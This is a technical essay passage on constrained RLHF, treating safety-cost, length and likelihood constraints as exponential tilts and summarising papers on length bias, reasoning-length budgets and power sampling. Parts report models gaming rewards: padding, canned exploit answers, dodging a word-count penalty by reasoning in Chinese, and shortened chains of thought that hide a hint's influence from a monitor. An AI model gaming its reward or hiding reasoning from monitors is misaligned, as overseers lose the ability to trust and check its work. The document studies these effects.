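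To fix this, they replace c with max(c, 0), so every safe answer counts as zero. The average in the example is then 0.5, which exceeds a limit of zero. The average of max(c, 0) can be zero only if no answer has a positive cost, so this limit restores the per-response rule that Dai and colleagues had relaxed.

For any finite multiplier, the solution is still an exponential tilt, with max(c, 0) as the statistic. This statistic is zero for every safe answer, so only reward changes the odds between safe answers. If the limit on its average is exactly zero, unsafe answers get zero probability. In training, Peng and colleagues apply the cost penalty only to the unsafe answers in each batch. They report better safety than the baselines for Alpaca-7B and Llama-3.2-3B without a loss of helpfulness. The method relies heavily on the sign of the cost, which was wrong for about one test answer in seven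 in the later rounds of Safe RLHF.

Other statistics detect different kinds of harm. The three policies below have the same average cost:

| Costs | Average | Share above zero | Average of max(c, 0) | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at −0.4 | −0.4 | 0% | 0 | −0.4 |
| 10% at +5, 90% at −1 | −0.4 | 10% | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1% at +50, 99% at −0.91 | −0.4 | 1% | 0.5 | 9.3 |

A cap on the share of costs above zero is the easiest to explain to users, but it counts a cost of 50 the same as a cost of 5. A cap on the average of max(c, 0) accounts for severity but does not distinguish between the last two policies.

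### High-confidence limits

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses the risk that a model passes a cost limit by luck. During training, the method requires the average cost plus K times its standard deviation to stay under the limit, where K depends on the confidence level and the number of samples. It then tests the trained model on held-out prompts. If an upper confidence bound on the average cost is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

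The guarantee bounds how often the procedure returns a model whose true average cost is above the limit. Safe answers can still offset harmful ones in that average, and all three policies in the table have a true average cost of zero or less.

The test can also be unreliable when harm is rare and severe, because it assumes that the sample average is approximately normal. Suppose 1% of answers have a cost of +100 and the rest −0.9, so the true average is 0.11 and the model should fail. A test on 100 prompts has a 37% chance of finding no harmful answers and passing the model, even if the developer asked for an error rate of 5%. A larger test reduces the problem. Chittepu and colleagues also describe a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which needs a known range for the costs but does not assume normality.

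The training constraint no longer produces a simple tilt in c, because a standard deviation is not the average of a fixed statistic. Setting the derivative to zero gives

q(y|x) = p(y|x) · exp( [ r − λ·( c + K·(c − m)²/(2s) ) ] / β ) / Z(x)

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of cost under the solution itself. We therefore have to solve for m and s together with the price. The allowed set is also not convex, so there may be several solutions, as with a cap on the variance of length.

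*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) compares high-confidence guarantees with limits on expected risk and finds that neither is better in every case. Limits on expected risk are tighter on average but permit occasional violations. Its method controls expected risk by rejecting some of a model's outputs, which can make it possible to deploy an otherwise unsafe model.

### Limits on the whole distribution of costs

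Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, sort all the costs of the trained model and all those of the reference policy, then compare the two sets rank by rank. Ideally the trained model has a lower or equal cost at every rank, a property called *first-order stochastic dominance*.

In training, they use a looser constraint that averages the improvements over the ranks, counting any rank where cost rose as zero, and requires the average to reach a target. If every answer from the reference policy had a cost of 0, the policy with 10% of costs at +5 and 90% at −1 would score 0.9, with no deduction for the harmful 10%. The researchers acknowledge this gap but say that such cost increases typically shrink towards zero during training.

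A developer can weight the ranks to choose which part of the distribution matters. With equal weights and no reversals, the constraint only limits average cost. Putting all the weight on the worst 10% limits their average cost, known in finance as *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). The example policy would fail this constraint because its worst 10% did not improve.

A direct cap on the average of the worst tenth has the solution

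q(y|x) = p(y|x) · exp( [ r − λ·max(c − v, 0)/0.1 ] / β ) / Z(x)

where v is the cost that separates the worst tenth from the rest under q itself. Below v, cost has no effect on the odds. For any fixed v this is an ordinary tilt, so in a small problem we could solve it for many values of v and keep the best result. The training method of Chittepu and colleagues instead gives each answer a bonus that drops in steps as its cost passes the current policy's quantiles, so the bonus for the same answer changes as the policy does.

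An experiment on Qwen2.5-3B compared seven weightings, with three runs each. The training cost model classified 55% of the starting model's answers as safe, compared with 93% after Safe RLHF. Equal weights gave 92%, no improvement on Safe RLHF, as the theory suggests. The CVaR weighting gave 97%, even though its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, because it removed more of the harmful answers and did less to make safe answers safer. Its answers also won fewer helpfulness comparisons against Safe RLHF, but three other weightings that emphasise high costs reached about 96% with helpfulness similar to Safe RLHF's.

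The advantage was smaller on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The best of these three weightings beat Safe RLHF on 30% of prompts, lost on 21%, and tied on the rest. CVaR won on 29% and lost on 25%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

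## What does a length constraint remove, and what does it leave?

A cap on average length works like a cap on average harm, with the number of tokens L(y) as the second statistic:

q(y) = p(y) · exp(λ·r(y)) · exp(−μ·L(y)) / Z

Here λ is the multiplier on reward and −μ is the multiplier on length, with μ zero or more because the constraint is a cap. Each token multiplies an output's weight by exp(−μ), in addition to lowering its probability under the reference policy. At μ = 0.01, the length penalty reduces an answer's weight by 1% for one extra token and by 63% for 100. In RLHF with β = 1/λ, this is equivalent to subtracting μ/λ from the reward for each token.

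These small factors compound. Suppose the reference policy has a 1% chance of stopping after each token, whatever it has written, so its answers average 100 tokens. Tilting with μ = 0.01 alone halves the average to 50. If a reward model instead over-rewards length by the same amount, a factor of exp(0.01) per token, the average rises to nearly 20,000. At a factor of exp(0.0101), the normaliser is infinite unless something else limits the length.

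### The part of reward that length does not predict

Suppose reward and length are jointly normal under p. The tilt then changes mean length by

λ·Cov(r, L) − μ·Var(L)

To hold mean length at its reference level, we set this to zero. That gives μ = λb, where b = Cov(r, L)/Var(L) is the slope of a linear regression of reward on length, in points per token. The exponent becomes

λ·r − μ·L = λ·(r − b·L)

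The expression in brackets is, up to a constant, the residual of that regression, the part of reward that length does not predict linearly. So raising reward while holding mean length fixed is the same as ordinary RLHF on the residual. With many prompts, b is again the slope within prompts.

If reward and length have correlation ρ, the residual has 1 − ρ² of reward's variance. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu et al., 2023) reports an average correlation of 0.72 among answers to the same question in WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, which leaves 48% of the variance. Suppose reward has a standard deviation of 1 and length has a standard deviation of 100 tokens. Raising mean reward by 1 with no length constraint then requires λ = 1 and a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, and mean length grows by 72 tokens. Achieving the same increase in reward with mean length fixed requires λ = 2.08, μ = 0.015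 and 1.04 nats.

When the scores are not normally distributed, the regression slope changes as the policy moves. The correct penalty per token, μ/λ, is then the average of the slopes along the path from p to the final policy. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used a constant penalty and tuned it by hand because the covariance between reward and length can keep shifting during training.

### How much of early RLHF was length?

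Singhal and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: WebGPT, technical questions from Stack Exchange, and synthetic conversations called RLCD. They grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and compared rewards within each band before and after training. They also trained models on a reward that ignored content and measured only how close an answer's length was to a target. Language models simulating human raters compared each trained model's answers with those of the model it started from.

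| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens before and after RLHF | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after ordinary RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is based on few comparisons, because answers from before and after training rarely had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%.

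Some evidence suggests that the win rates don't just reflect a preference for long answers among the simulated raters. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave an average of 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty blocks repetitive filler, so the model has to add description instead. If so, a length constraint would remove some useful detail along with the padding.

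Rewarding length stops helping after enough training. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) rewarded answers by word count, with no target length, and used a 34-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for true quality. The reward model's scores rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell. Singhal and colleagues had trained for at most 400 steps.

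Early length penalties were hard to use. Singhal and colleagues found that training with a penalty did not raise reward on WebGPT or Stack Exchange. On RLCD, the penalty cut answers from 94 to 72 tokens, but the shorter answers won only 44% of comparisons against those from ordinary RLHF.

### Separating length from quality inside the reward model

Chen and colleagues gave the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Training fits their sum to human comparisons. It also pushes the quality output's correlation with length towards zero and increases the length output's correlation with length. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality output. This resembles the residual reward, except that the network learns what to subtract.

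The rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on human preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. A length penalty also improved the trade-off between length and quality, but by less. When answers were of similar length, eight student raters preferred those from models trained on the quality output to those from models trained with a length penalty.

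The quality output still favoured longer answers. It was right on 82.4% of pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, but on only 45.4% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. People chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. These figures imply that the quality output chose the longer answer in about 73%, compared with about 78% for the ordinary reward model. A model's scores can therefore have almost no correlation with length across a whole dataset and still favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

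Fein and colleagues warn of this problem in corrections fitted to pooled data. They instead find a direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates long answers from short ones, and remove it. They tested this by choosing the best of 64 answers to each prompt. Across five reward models, the average size of the correlation between reward and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on general instructions. On school mathematics it fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

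Reward models still favour length in some settings. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) asked five of them which of two short scenarios was more pleasant for the people involved. Each extra token raised the log-odds of preferring a scenario by 0.07 to 0.14, so ten extra tokens multiplied the odds by two to four.

### What survives when average length is fixed?

A constraint on mean length doesn't remove a non-linear dependence of reward on length. Suppose a reward model overrates very short and very long answers by giving z² points to an answer whose length is z standard deviations from the mean. If lengths are normally distributed, reward and length have no linear correlation, so μ is zero. A tilt with λ = 0.25 doubles the mean reward and leaves the mean length unchanged. But it also doubles the variance of length, and the share of answers more than two of the original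 standard deviations above the mean rises from 2.3% to 7.9%. Fixing the average of z² as well would remove this exploit.

The dependence of reward on length can differ by prompt. If a reward model rewards length too much on essays and brevity too much on calculations, the two effects can cancel when prompts are pooled. A constraint on overall mean length then lets essays grow while calculations shrink. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the models that Fein and colleagues found to penalise long mathematics solutions, had a rank correlation of +0.27 between reward and length on a mixed set of prompts. A single length penalty fitted to that correlation would strengthen the bias against long mathematics solutions.

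Longer answers can also help more on some prompts than on others. Kim and Seo rewarded length only on open-ended questions and rewarded similarity to a reference answer on closed ones. Of the four rewards they compared, this combined reward raised the stand-in for true quality most consistently.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as sources of bias alongside length. Fixing mean length removes only the part of such a feature's advantage that length accounts for. Suppose that in the normal example the number of exclamation marks has a correlation of 0.3 with reward and none with length. Raising mean reward by 1 then increases exclamation marks by 0.3 standard deviations without the length constraint and by 0.62 with it, because λ has to roughly double when length is fixed. The rise in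 stated confidence that Lamparth and colleagues saw under a length penalty may have a similar cause.

Some of these biases concern content. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five models then preferred the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing one internal direction had reduced length bias, but it could not reduce this bias without also reducing agreement with users who were right. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* found that social biases also remained after adjusting for length.

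### Average targets, per-prompt targets and hard caps

Since 2025, much of the work on length has focused on reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, so padding earns no undeserved reward. Developers limit length to save time and money, and they can choose among three kinds of limit.

| Limit | Factor in the exact tilt | Long answers to hard problems |
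|---|---|---|
| Average over all prompts | exp(−μL), with one μ | Allowed if other answers are short enough |
| Average for each prompt | exp(−μL), with a separate μ for each prompt | Allowed only if other answers to the same problem are short |
| Hard cap on each output | 1 up to the cap, 0 beyond it | Forbidden |

*LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets a target for average length and adjusts the weight of its length penalty during training, as in Safe RLHF and *Leash* (2025). Penalising every token made answers extremely short and training unstable, so it penalises only tokens beyond the budget, much as Peng and colleagues penalise only unsafe answers. This changes the problem slightly, and the resulting guarantee is loose. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a training maximum of about 4,000, it allows accuracy to fall up to 50 percentage points below the best possible.

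*L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) sets a length target for each prompt by adding an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens." The model earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses 0.0003 points for each token above or below the target. Its outputs were about 3% off target on mathematics and 20% to 40% off on unfamiliar subjects. A second version, L1-Max, treats the number as a soft maximum. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) also describes training on exact targets and then on soft maximums, with budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

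*ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cuts off each output at a fixed length during training. An unfinished answer gets zero reward, the same as a wrong one, so the cap changes the reward and is not a true filter. Without the cut-off, the trained models still write long answers to hard problems. One model, trained with a cap that fell in stages to 2,000 tokens, averaged 5,631 tokens on the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

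### What happens to accuracy?

Liu, Zhao and colleagues compared these methods on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepScaleR, and averaged the results over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Mean tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5,176 | 51.1% |
| More reinforcement learning, no length penalty | 3,484 | 48.4% |
| Penalty of fixed strength | 3,277 | 47.2% |
| Soft maximum for each prompt (L1-Max) | 2,231 | 45.4% |
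| Hard cap, tightened in stages (ThinkPrune) | 2,819 | 49.7% |
| Average target (LACONIC) | 2,462 | 50.3% |

The average target did best, but even training without a penalty shortened answers by a third and lowered scores by 2.7 points. A probable reason is that this training also cut off outputs at about 4,000 tokens.

Differences between such methods may owe more to the training algorithm than to the kind of limit. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that with a hard cap, nearly half of the prompts initially gave no useful signal because all 16 attempts earned zero. They discarded prompts on which every attempt scored the same and made two other changes to the algorithm. A seven-billion-parameter model's responses then shortened from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and its accuracy rose on all five benchmarks. When they trained with other penalties in the same way, the results lay along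 the same trade-off curve between length and accuracy.

Stronger models may have fewer tokens they can lose without losing accuracy. Hou and colleagues cut the output of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 10,355 tokens to 3,574, and its accuracy rose from 56.8% to 57.4%. For QwQ-32B, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, a cut from 8,763 tokens to 4,494 lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 82.4%.

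If the penalty per token is too large, a model can increase its reward by giving shorter answers, even if more of them are wrong. In an experiment from *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model received 1 point for a correct answer and lost 0.005 points per token. Its answers to school mathematics problems shrank from 78 tokens to 29, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. The average reward after the penalty still rose from 0.15 to 0.21, so training had improved the objective.

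A uniform length penalty also tends to reduce accuracy most on hard problems. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that penalizing every reasoning step equally severely reduced accuracy on problems like those in the AIME. Some methods therefore use a smaller per-token penalty on problems the model rarely solves, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

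Some shortening can improve accuracy. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three models with length penalties of different strengths. One model scored 24.7% on the AIME at about 6,600 tokens with a penalty, and 19.5% at over 12,000 tokens without one. As outputs grew longer, the model's most common answer was correct on more problems, but individual attempts differed from it more often. A developer who takes a majority vote over many attempts may therefore prefer a looser limit than one who uses a single attempt.

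### Do shorter chains of thought leave out something important?

In tests by Liu, Dong and colleagues on the AIME, training cut the average number of reasoning steps from 461 to 118. The average fell from 245 to 108 in correct answers and from 736 to 131 in incorrect ones, so most of the cut came from failed attempts. Words such as "wait" and "however", which often mark a change of approach, fell from 207 per answer to 51. Accuracy held up, so the model evidently didn't need most of these steps, but they may still be useful to people who read the reasoning to check a model.

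Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested how training for shorter reasoning affects faithfulness in three models. They used a hard length cap, per-prompt length targets, and a reward for being shorter than other attempts at the same problem. They measured faithfulness by how much a chain of thought helped other language models predict the trained model's answers to similar questions. Faithfulness fell in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the trained models answered less consistently. However, one model's reasoning became 65% shorter and slightly more faithful.

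They also added misleading hints to medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a particular wrong answer. A monitor read the reasoning to detect whether the hint had changed the answer. Most trained models' scores fell only slightly on this test, but the tightest target, 512 tokens, lowered one model's score from 0.87 to 0.62. In another model, the share of hint-matching answers whose reasoning ignored the hint rose from 6% to 40%. The loss depended more on how much training had shortened the reasoning than on its final length.

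A length limit can also fail to control the quantity it targets. Lewis-Lim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that penalized word count, in which models learned to get around the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. Written Chinese does not put spaces between words, so a simple word counter would probably have counted very few.

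## Why does a constraint on reference likelihood act as a change of temperature?

The likelihood constraint, a floor on the average of log p(y), guards against strings that the reference policy p would almost never write. With multiplier λ on reward and μ on log-likelihood, the tilt is

q(y) = p(y) · exp(λ·r(y)) · exp(μ·log p(y)) / Z

Since exp(μ·log p(y)) is just p(y) to the power μ, this simplifies to

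q(y) = p(y)^(1+μ) · exp(λ·r(y)) / Z

We can also take the power outside:

q(y) ∝ [ p(y) · exp( λ·r(y)/(1+μ) ) ]^(1+μ)

The expression in brackets is the one-reward tilt with the smaller multiplier λ/(1+μ). Raising it to the power 1+μ shifts probability from unlikely outputs to likely ones. By convention, a distribution at temperature T is proportional to the original raised to the power 1/T, so the constraint sets an effective temperature of 1/(1+μ). In RLHF, adding γ times the average log-likelihood to an objective with KL penalty β gives μ = γ/β.

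In the three-answer example, holding mean reward at 1.5 made 14.3% of answers vague, 21.4% plain and 64.3% long, with an average log-likelihood of −1.287. Raising that average to −1.271 at the same mean reward requires μ = 1 and λ = log 4, which changes the shares to 16.7%, 16.7% and 66.7%. The vague answer's share rises because it is the most likely under p, and the long, padded answer's share rises to offset the lost reward.

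For any two answers, the log-odds under q are 1+μ times their log-odds under p, plus λ times the difference in reward. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that even ordinary RLHF can prefer the answer with lower reward if the reference policy favours it strongly enough. A likelihood constraint makes this more common. Suppose answer A is 20 times less probable than answer B under p but earns 2 more points of reward, with λ = 2. Then q favours A by 2.7 to 1 at μ = 0, but favours B by 1.6 to 1 at μ = 0.5.

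### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus has the opposite effect. The *entropy* H(q) = −Σ q(y) log q(y) measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. With a bonus of weight α beside a KL penalty of weight β, training maximises

average reward − β · KL(q‖p) + α · H(q)

The KL divergence is the average of log q minus the average of log p, so this equals

average reward + β · (average of log p) − (β + α) · (average of log q)

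Dividing by β + α gives the usual problem, with the solution

q(y) = p(y)^(β/(β+α)) · exp( r(y)/(β+α) ) / Z

The exponent on p is now below one, so the bonus flattens p. The effective temperature is 1 + α/β, so when α = β, the bonus replaces p with its square root. The bonus also weakens the reward factor by raising it to the same power, so the result is the whole RLHF solution at temperature 1 + α/β.

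*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proposed separating the two weights in this way to restore diversity. Suppose p gives two answers equal probability, and 80% of raters prefer the first. The Bradley–Terry rewards then differ by log 4. At β = 0.1, RLHF multiplies the odds by 4 to the power 10, so the model gives the first answer 99.9999% of the time. If the total weight on entropy, β + α, is 1, the odds are 4 to 1 and match the raters. Some sharpening can still be useful when disagreement is noise, because it acts like a majority vote. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used.

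### What does a likelihood floor limit?

Rearranging the definition of KL divergence gives an identity for any policy q:

−(average of log p under q) = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

A floor on average log-likelihood is therefore a cap on the sum of entropy and divergence from p. A policy can move further from p and still meet the floor if its entropy falls enough to compensate. If the developer sets the floor at the reference policy's average log-likelihood, the cap is H(p), because the reference policy has zero divergence from itself. Each nat of divergence then requires a loss of at least one nat of entropy relative to p.

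Whether the floor binds depends on how reward and likelihood vary together. A small increase in λ changes the average log-likelihood at the rate Cov(r, log p). If likelier answers tend to earn more reward, the reward tilt raises average likelihood by itself, and a floor at the reference level is slack at first. If they tend to earn less, the floor binds at once. In the three-answer example, the floor cannot be met at a mean reward of 1.5, which allows at most 25% vague answers. The average log-likelihood is then at most −1.21, below the reference policy's −1.04.

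A learned reward may already contain a likelihood term. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a "typicality bias", a tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text. If a reward model adds c points for each nat of log-likelihood, the ordinary RLHF solution contains p to the power 1 + c/β. With c = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the effective temperature is 2/3 without any added constraint.

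The same μ also changes the answer distribution much more for some prompts than for others. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) shows that for small μ and no reward, the divergence from p is about μ²/2 times the variance of log p. At μ = 0.1, if log p has a standard deviation of 3 nats across a prompt's answers, the divergence is about 0.05 nats. If the standard deviation is 30 nats and log p is roughly normal, the divergence is 4.5 nats.

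### Gibberish and canned answers

The constraint works well against strings that are individually very improbable. The high-reward token sequence that Kwa and colleagues found had a log-probability of about −1,340. Even μ = 0.1 lowers the odds of that sequence relative to an ordinary answer with a log-probability of −200 by a further factor of exp(114).

But log p(y) measures the probability of one exact string, and good answers usually have many possible wordings. If a kind of answer has total probability P, spread evenly over N wordings, its total weight after sharpening is

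N · (P/N)^(1+μ) = P^(1+μ) / N^μ

More wordings therefore mean a larger loss. Suppose a million honest answers share probability 0.9, and one canned answer that exploits the reward model has probability 0.0001. The exploit is rare as a kind of answer, but it is 111 times as probable as any single honest answer. Each unit of μ therefore divides the odds in favour of honest answers by 111. For comparison, suppose that a trillion nonsense strings share a probability of one in a million. Before any reward, the odds are:

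| Effective temperature | Honest answers against the canned one | Honest answers against nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (entropy bonus equal to KL penalty) | 95,000 : 1 | 0.95 : 1 |
| 1 (reference policy) | 9,000 : 1 | 900,000 : 1 |
| 2/3 (μ = 0.5) | 850 : 1 | 9 × 10¹¹ : 1 |
| 1/2 (μ = 1) | 81 : 1 | 8 × 10¹⁷ : 1 |
| 1/4 (μ = 3) | 1 : 152 | 7 × 10⁴¹ : 1 |

Above μ = 1.93, the canned answer is more likely than all the honest ones combined. A reward model that overrates the canned answer lowers this threshold. If it overrates that answer by 2 points and λ = 2, the answer's odds rise by another factor of 55. The honest answers combined are then 165 times as likely as the canned one without the likelihood constraint, but only 1.5 times as likely at μ = 1.

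No choice of floor avoids this, because the exploit passes every likelihood floor that the honest answers pass. A policy that always gives the canned answer has an average log-likelihood of −9.2, while one that gives only the honest answers, in equal shares, has −13.9. The same may be true of the earlier exploit that made up one output in a billion. If that exploit is a single string, its log-likelihood is about −21, compared with about −200 for a typical 200-token answer at 1 nat per token.

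An entropy bonus reverses both effects, as the first row shows. It makes the canned answer rarer, but nonsense becomes as common as honest answers because there are so many nonsense strings.

### Why is this different from the temperature setting used in sampling?

Most language model software has a temperature setting that applies to one token at a time. At each step, it raises the probability of every possible next token to the power 1/T and renormalises. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that this generally gives a different distribution from raising the probability of whole outputs to the same power.

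In their example, one first token leads to a single answer with probability 0.40, and another leads to two answers with probability 0.25 each. At T = 1/2, the per-token setting adds the probabilities of the answers after each first token, then squares the totals, so the odds between the two tokens are 0.40² to 0.50², or 16 to 25. Whole-output temperature squares each answer's probability before adding, which gives 0.40² to 0.25² + 0.25², or 16 to 12.5. Whole-output temperature therefore favours tokens that lead to a few likely answers over tokens that lead to many less likely ones.

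Per-token and whole-output temperatures can have opposite effects on the canned answer. Suppose the first token reveals whether an answer will be honest or canned, with odds of 9,000 to 1 in favor of honest. A per-token temperature of 1/2 squares those odds to 81 million to 1, while a whole-output temperature of 1/2 lowers them to 81 to 1. A likelihood constraint therefore may not remove canned answers even if a low sampling temperature does.

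As with a reward tilt, the correct probability of a token depends on everything that could follow it. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) shows that the low-temperature probability of a token includes an extra factor, the sum of the probabilities of all possible continuations, each raised to the power 1/T. This sum is hard to compute because the number of continuations grows exponentially with length.

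### The hidden length penalty

An output's log-likelihood is the sum of its tokens' log-likelihoods, none of which is positive. At a typical log-likelihood of −1 nat per token, the factor p(y)^μ works like a length penalty of μ per token, though it penalizes predictable tokens less and surprising ones more.

The earlier reference policy has a 1% chance of stopping after each token, so its answers average 100 tokens. If each token is one of two equally likely words, a whole-output temperature of 1/2 reduces the average to about 2 tokens. A per-token temperature of 1/2 instead raises it to about 4,900, because stopping is already the least likely option at each step and becomes even less likely.

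An obvious remedy is to constrain the average log-likelihood per token, log p(y)/L(y), where L(y) is the number of tokens. The solution is still an exponential tilt, but p now enters with an exponent that depends on the output:

q(y) = p(y)^(1 + μ/L(y)) · exp(λ·r(y)) / Z

With μ = 50, the exponent is 2 for a 50-token answer and 1.1 for a 500-token one, so no single temperature describes the result. Nor does one describe the result of a cap on average *perplexity*, the exponential of minus the log-likelihood per token.

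Dividing by length also favors repetition. Suppose a 100-token answer has a log-likelihood of −1 nat per token, and the model then repeats it nine times at −0.01 nats per token because the text is now easy to predict. The total log-likelihood falls slightly, from −100 to −109, but the average per token rises from −1 to −0.11.

A third option keeps the change of temperature. The developer can require that the total log-likelihood of all the policy's outputs, divided by their total number of tokens, be at least −c. This is an ordinary average constraint on log p(y) + c·L(y), and its factor is p(y)^μ · exp(μ·c·L(y)). The solution has an effective temperature of 1/(1+μ) and a bonus of μ·c per token, which cancels the length penalty for text with an average log-likelihood of −c nats per token. The constraint still favors repetitive text, because its log-likelihood per token is higher than −c.

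### Likelihood terms in selection and training

*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) tested a likelihood term in best-of-N sampling. A seven-billion-parameter model wrote 128 responses to each prompt, and the system returned the response y with the highest reward plus β log p(y). The added term is a KL penalty for a policy that always gives the same output, because such a policy has zero entropy and its divergence is therefore −log p(y).

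Ichihara and colleagues used five reward models on three datasets and judged the results with a separate, stronger reward model. The likelihood term never beat ordinary best-of-N. Its win rate ranged from 13.9% to 50%, even though they chose β on separate prompts. The best β was always the smallest they tried, 0.0001. They note that log-likelihood favoured short responses and may have been only weakly related to reward. When they penalised short responses instead, by subtracting β divided by the number of tokens, win rates were between 49.9% and 54.8%. The judge may have favoured longer responses, so this small gain is less certain than the failure of the likelihood term.

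They also tried choosing among the 128 responses at random, with weights p(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Because the responses were already samples from p, weighting them by p again roughly squares p, as μ = 1 would. In 10 of the 15 settings, this method did worse against ordinary best-of-N than picking a response uniformly at random did.

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, used reinforcement learning to train small models on mathematics towards p(y)^(1+μ) · exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) rewards a correct final answer. A stronger reward factor made the models more accurate and training more stable. On easier problems, training on the reward alone worked best. On competition problems, mild sharpening (μ = 0.25) sometimes helped slightly, but strong sharpening made training unstable.

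The researchers also trained on log-likelihood as the only reward. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, fell to 19.6% by the end of training, compared with 66.9% for a model trained on correct answers. The training reward kept rising as accuracy fell, so the problem was the objective, not the optimiser. The main cause was that the model could raise its reward by stopping early. When the researchers removed this advantage by leaving the end-of-output marker out of the likelihood, final accuracy was 60.0%.

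### Sampling from powers of the reference policy

*Power sampling* uses the likelihood factor without a reward. It is meant to draw whole outputs from p(y)^α with α above 1, so α = 1+μ. Karan and Du used α = 4, an effective temperature of 1/4. Their method picks a random position in a partial answer, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the rewrite mainly by comparing likelihoods. With enough repetitions, the outputs would follow p⁴ exactly. They used ten repetitions for each block of 192 tokens, which took about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

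Power sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% that the model reached after reinforcement learning on similar problems. A per-token temperature of 1/4 gave 69.0%, so most of the gain did not require whole-output sampling. The difference between the two methods was larger for Phi-3.5-mini on HumanEval, a programming test, where ordinary sampling scored 21.3%, per-token temperature 58.5% and power sampling 73.2%.

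The average response to MATH500 grew from 600 tokens to 679, which suggests that the outputs did not follow p⁴, since exact sharpening should favour short answers. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found that such methods keep mostly the candidates with the highest likelihood and discard the rest. The candidates' log-likelihoods differ by tens of nats, so the exact value of α hardly matters. The paper reports the same behaviour in *Power-SMC* (2026), a faster method that extends many partial answers in parallel and repeatedly resamples them by weight. In one run with 64 partial answers, the final set had only six distinct beginnings.

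To test p⁴ itself, Talwar and colleagues trained models to match it, starting from a per-token temperature of 1/4 so that training had to learn only the factor for the future. They compared the results with simpler methods on MATH500:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B base | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0% | 73.1% | 38.9% |
| Per-token temperature 1/4 | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
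| Best-of-N by total log-likelihood | 62.6% | 75.9% | 43.8% |
| Best-of-N by log-likelihood per token | 67.2% | 77.0% | 43.8% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |
| Training to match p⁴ | collapsed | 78.4% | 43.6% |

The base model collapsed into very short answers, as expected from the length penalty. The instruction-tuned Qwen model probably avoided this because it had learned a strong tendency to write full answers. It also improved from 35.9% to 41.0% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while Phi gained almost nothing on that test. Sampling closer to p⁴ helped one model and badly hurt another, and much of the benefit of power sampling seems to come from picking likely answers without reaching the target distribution.

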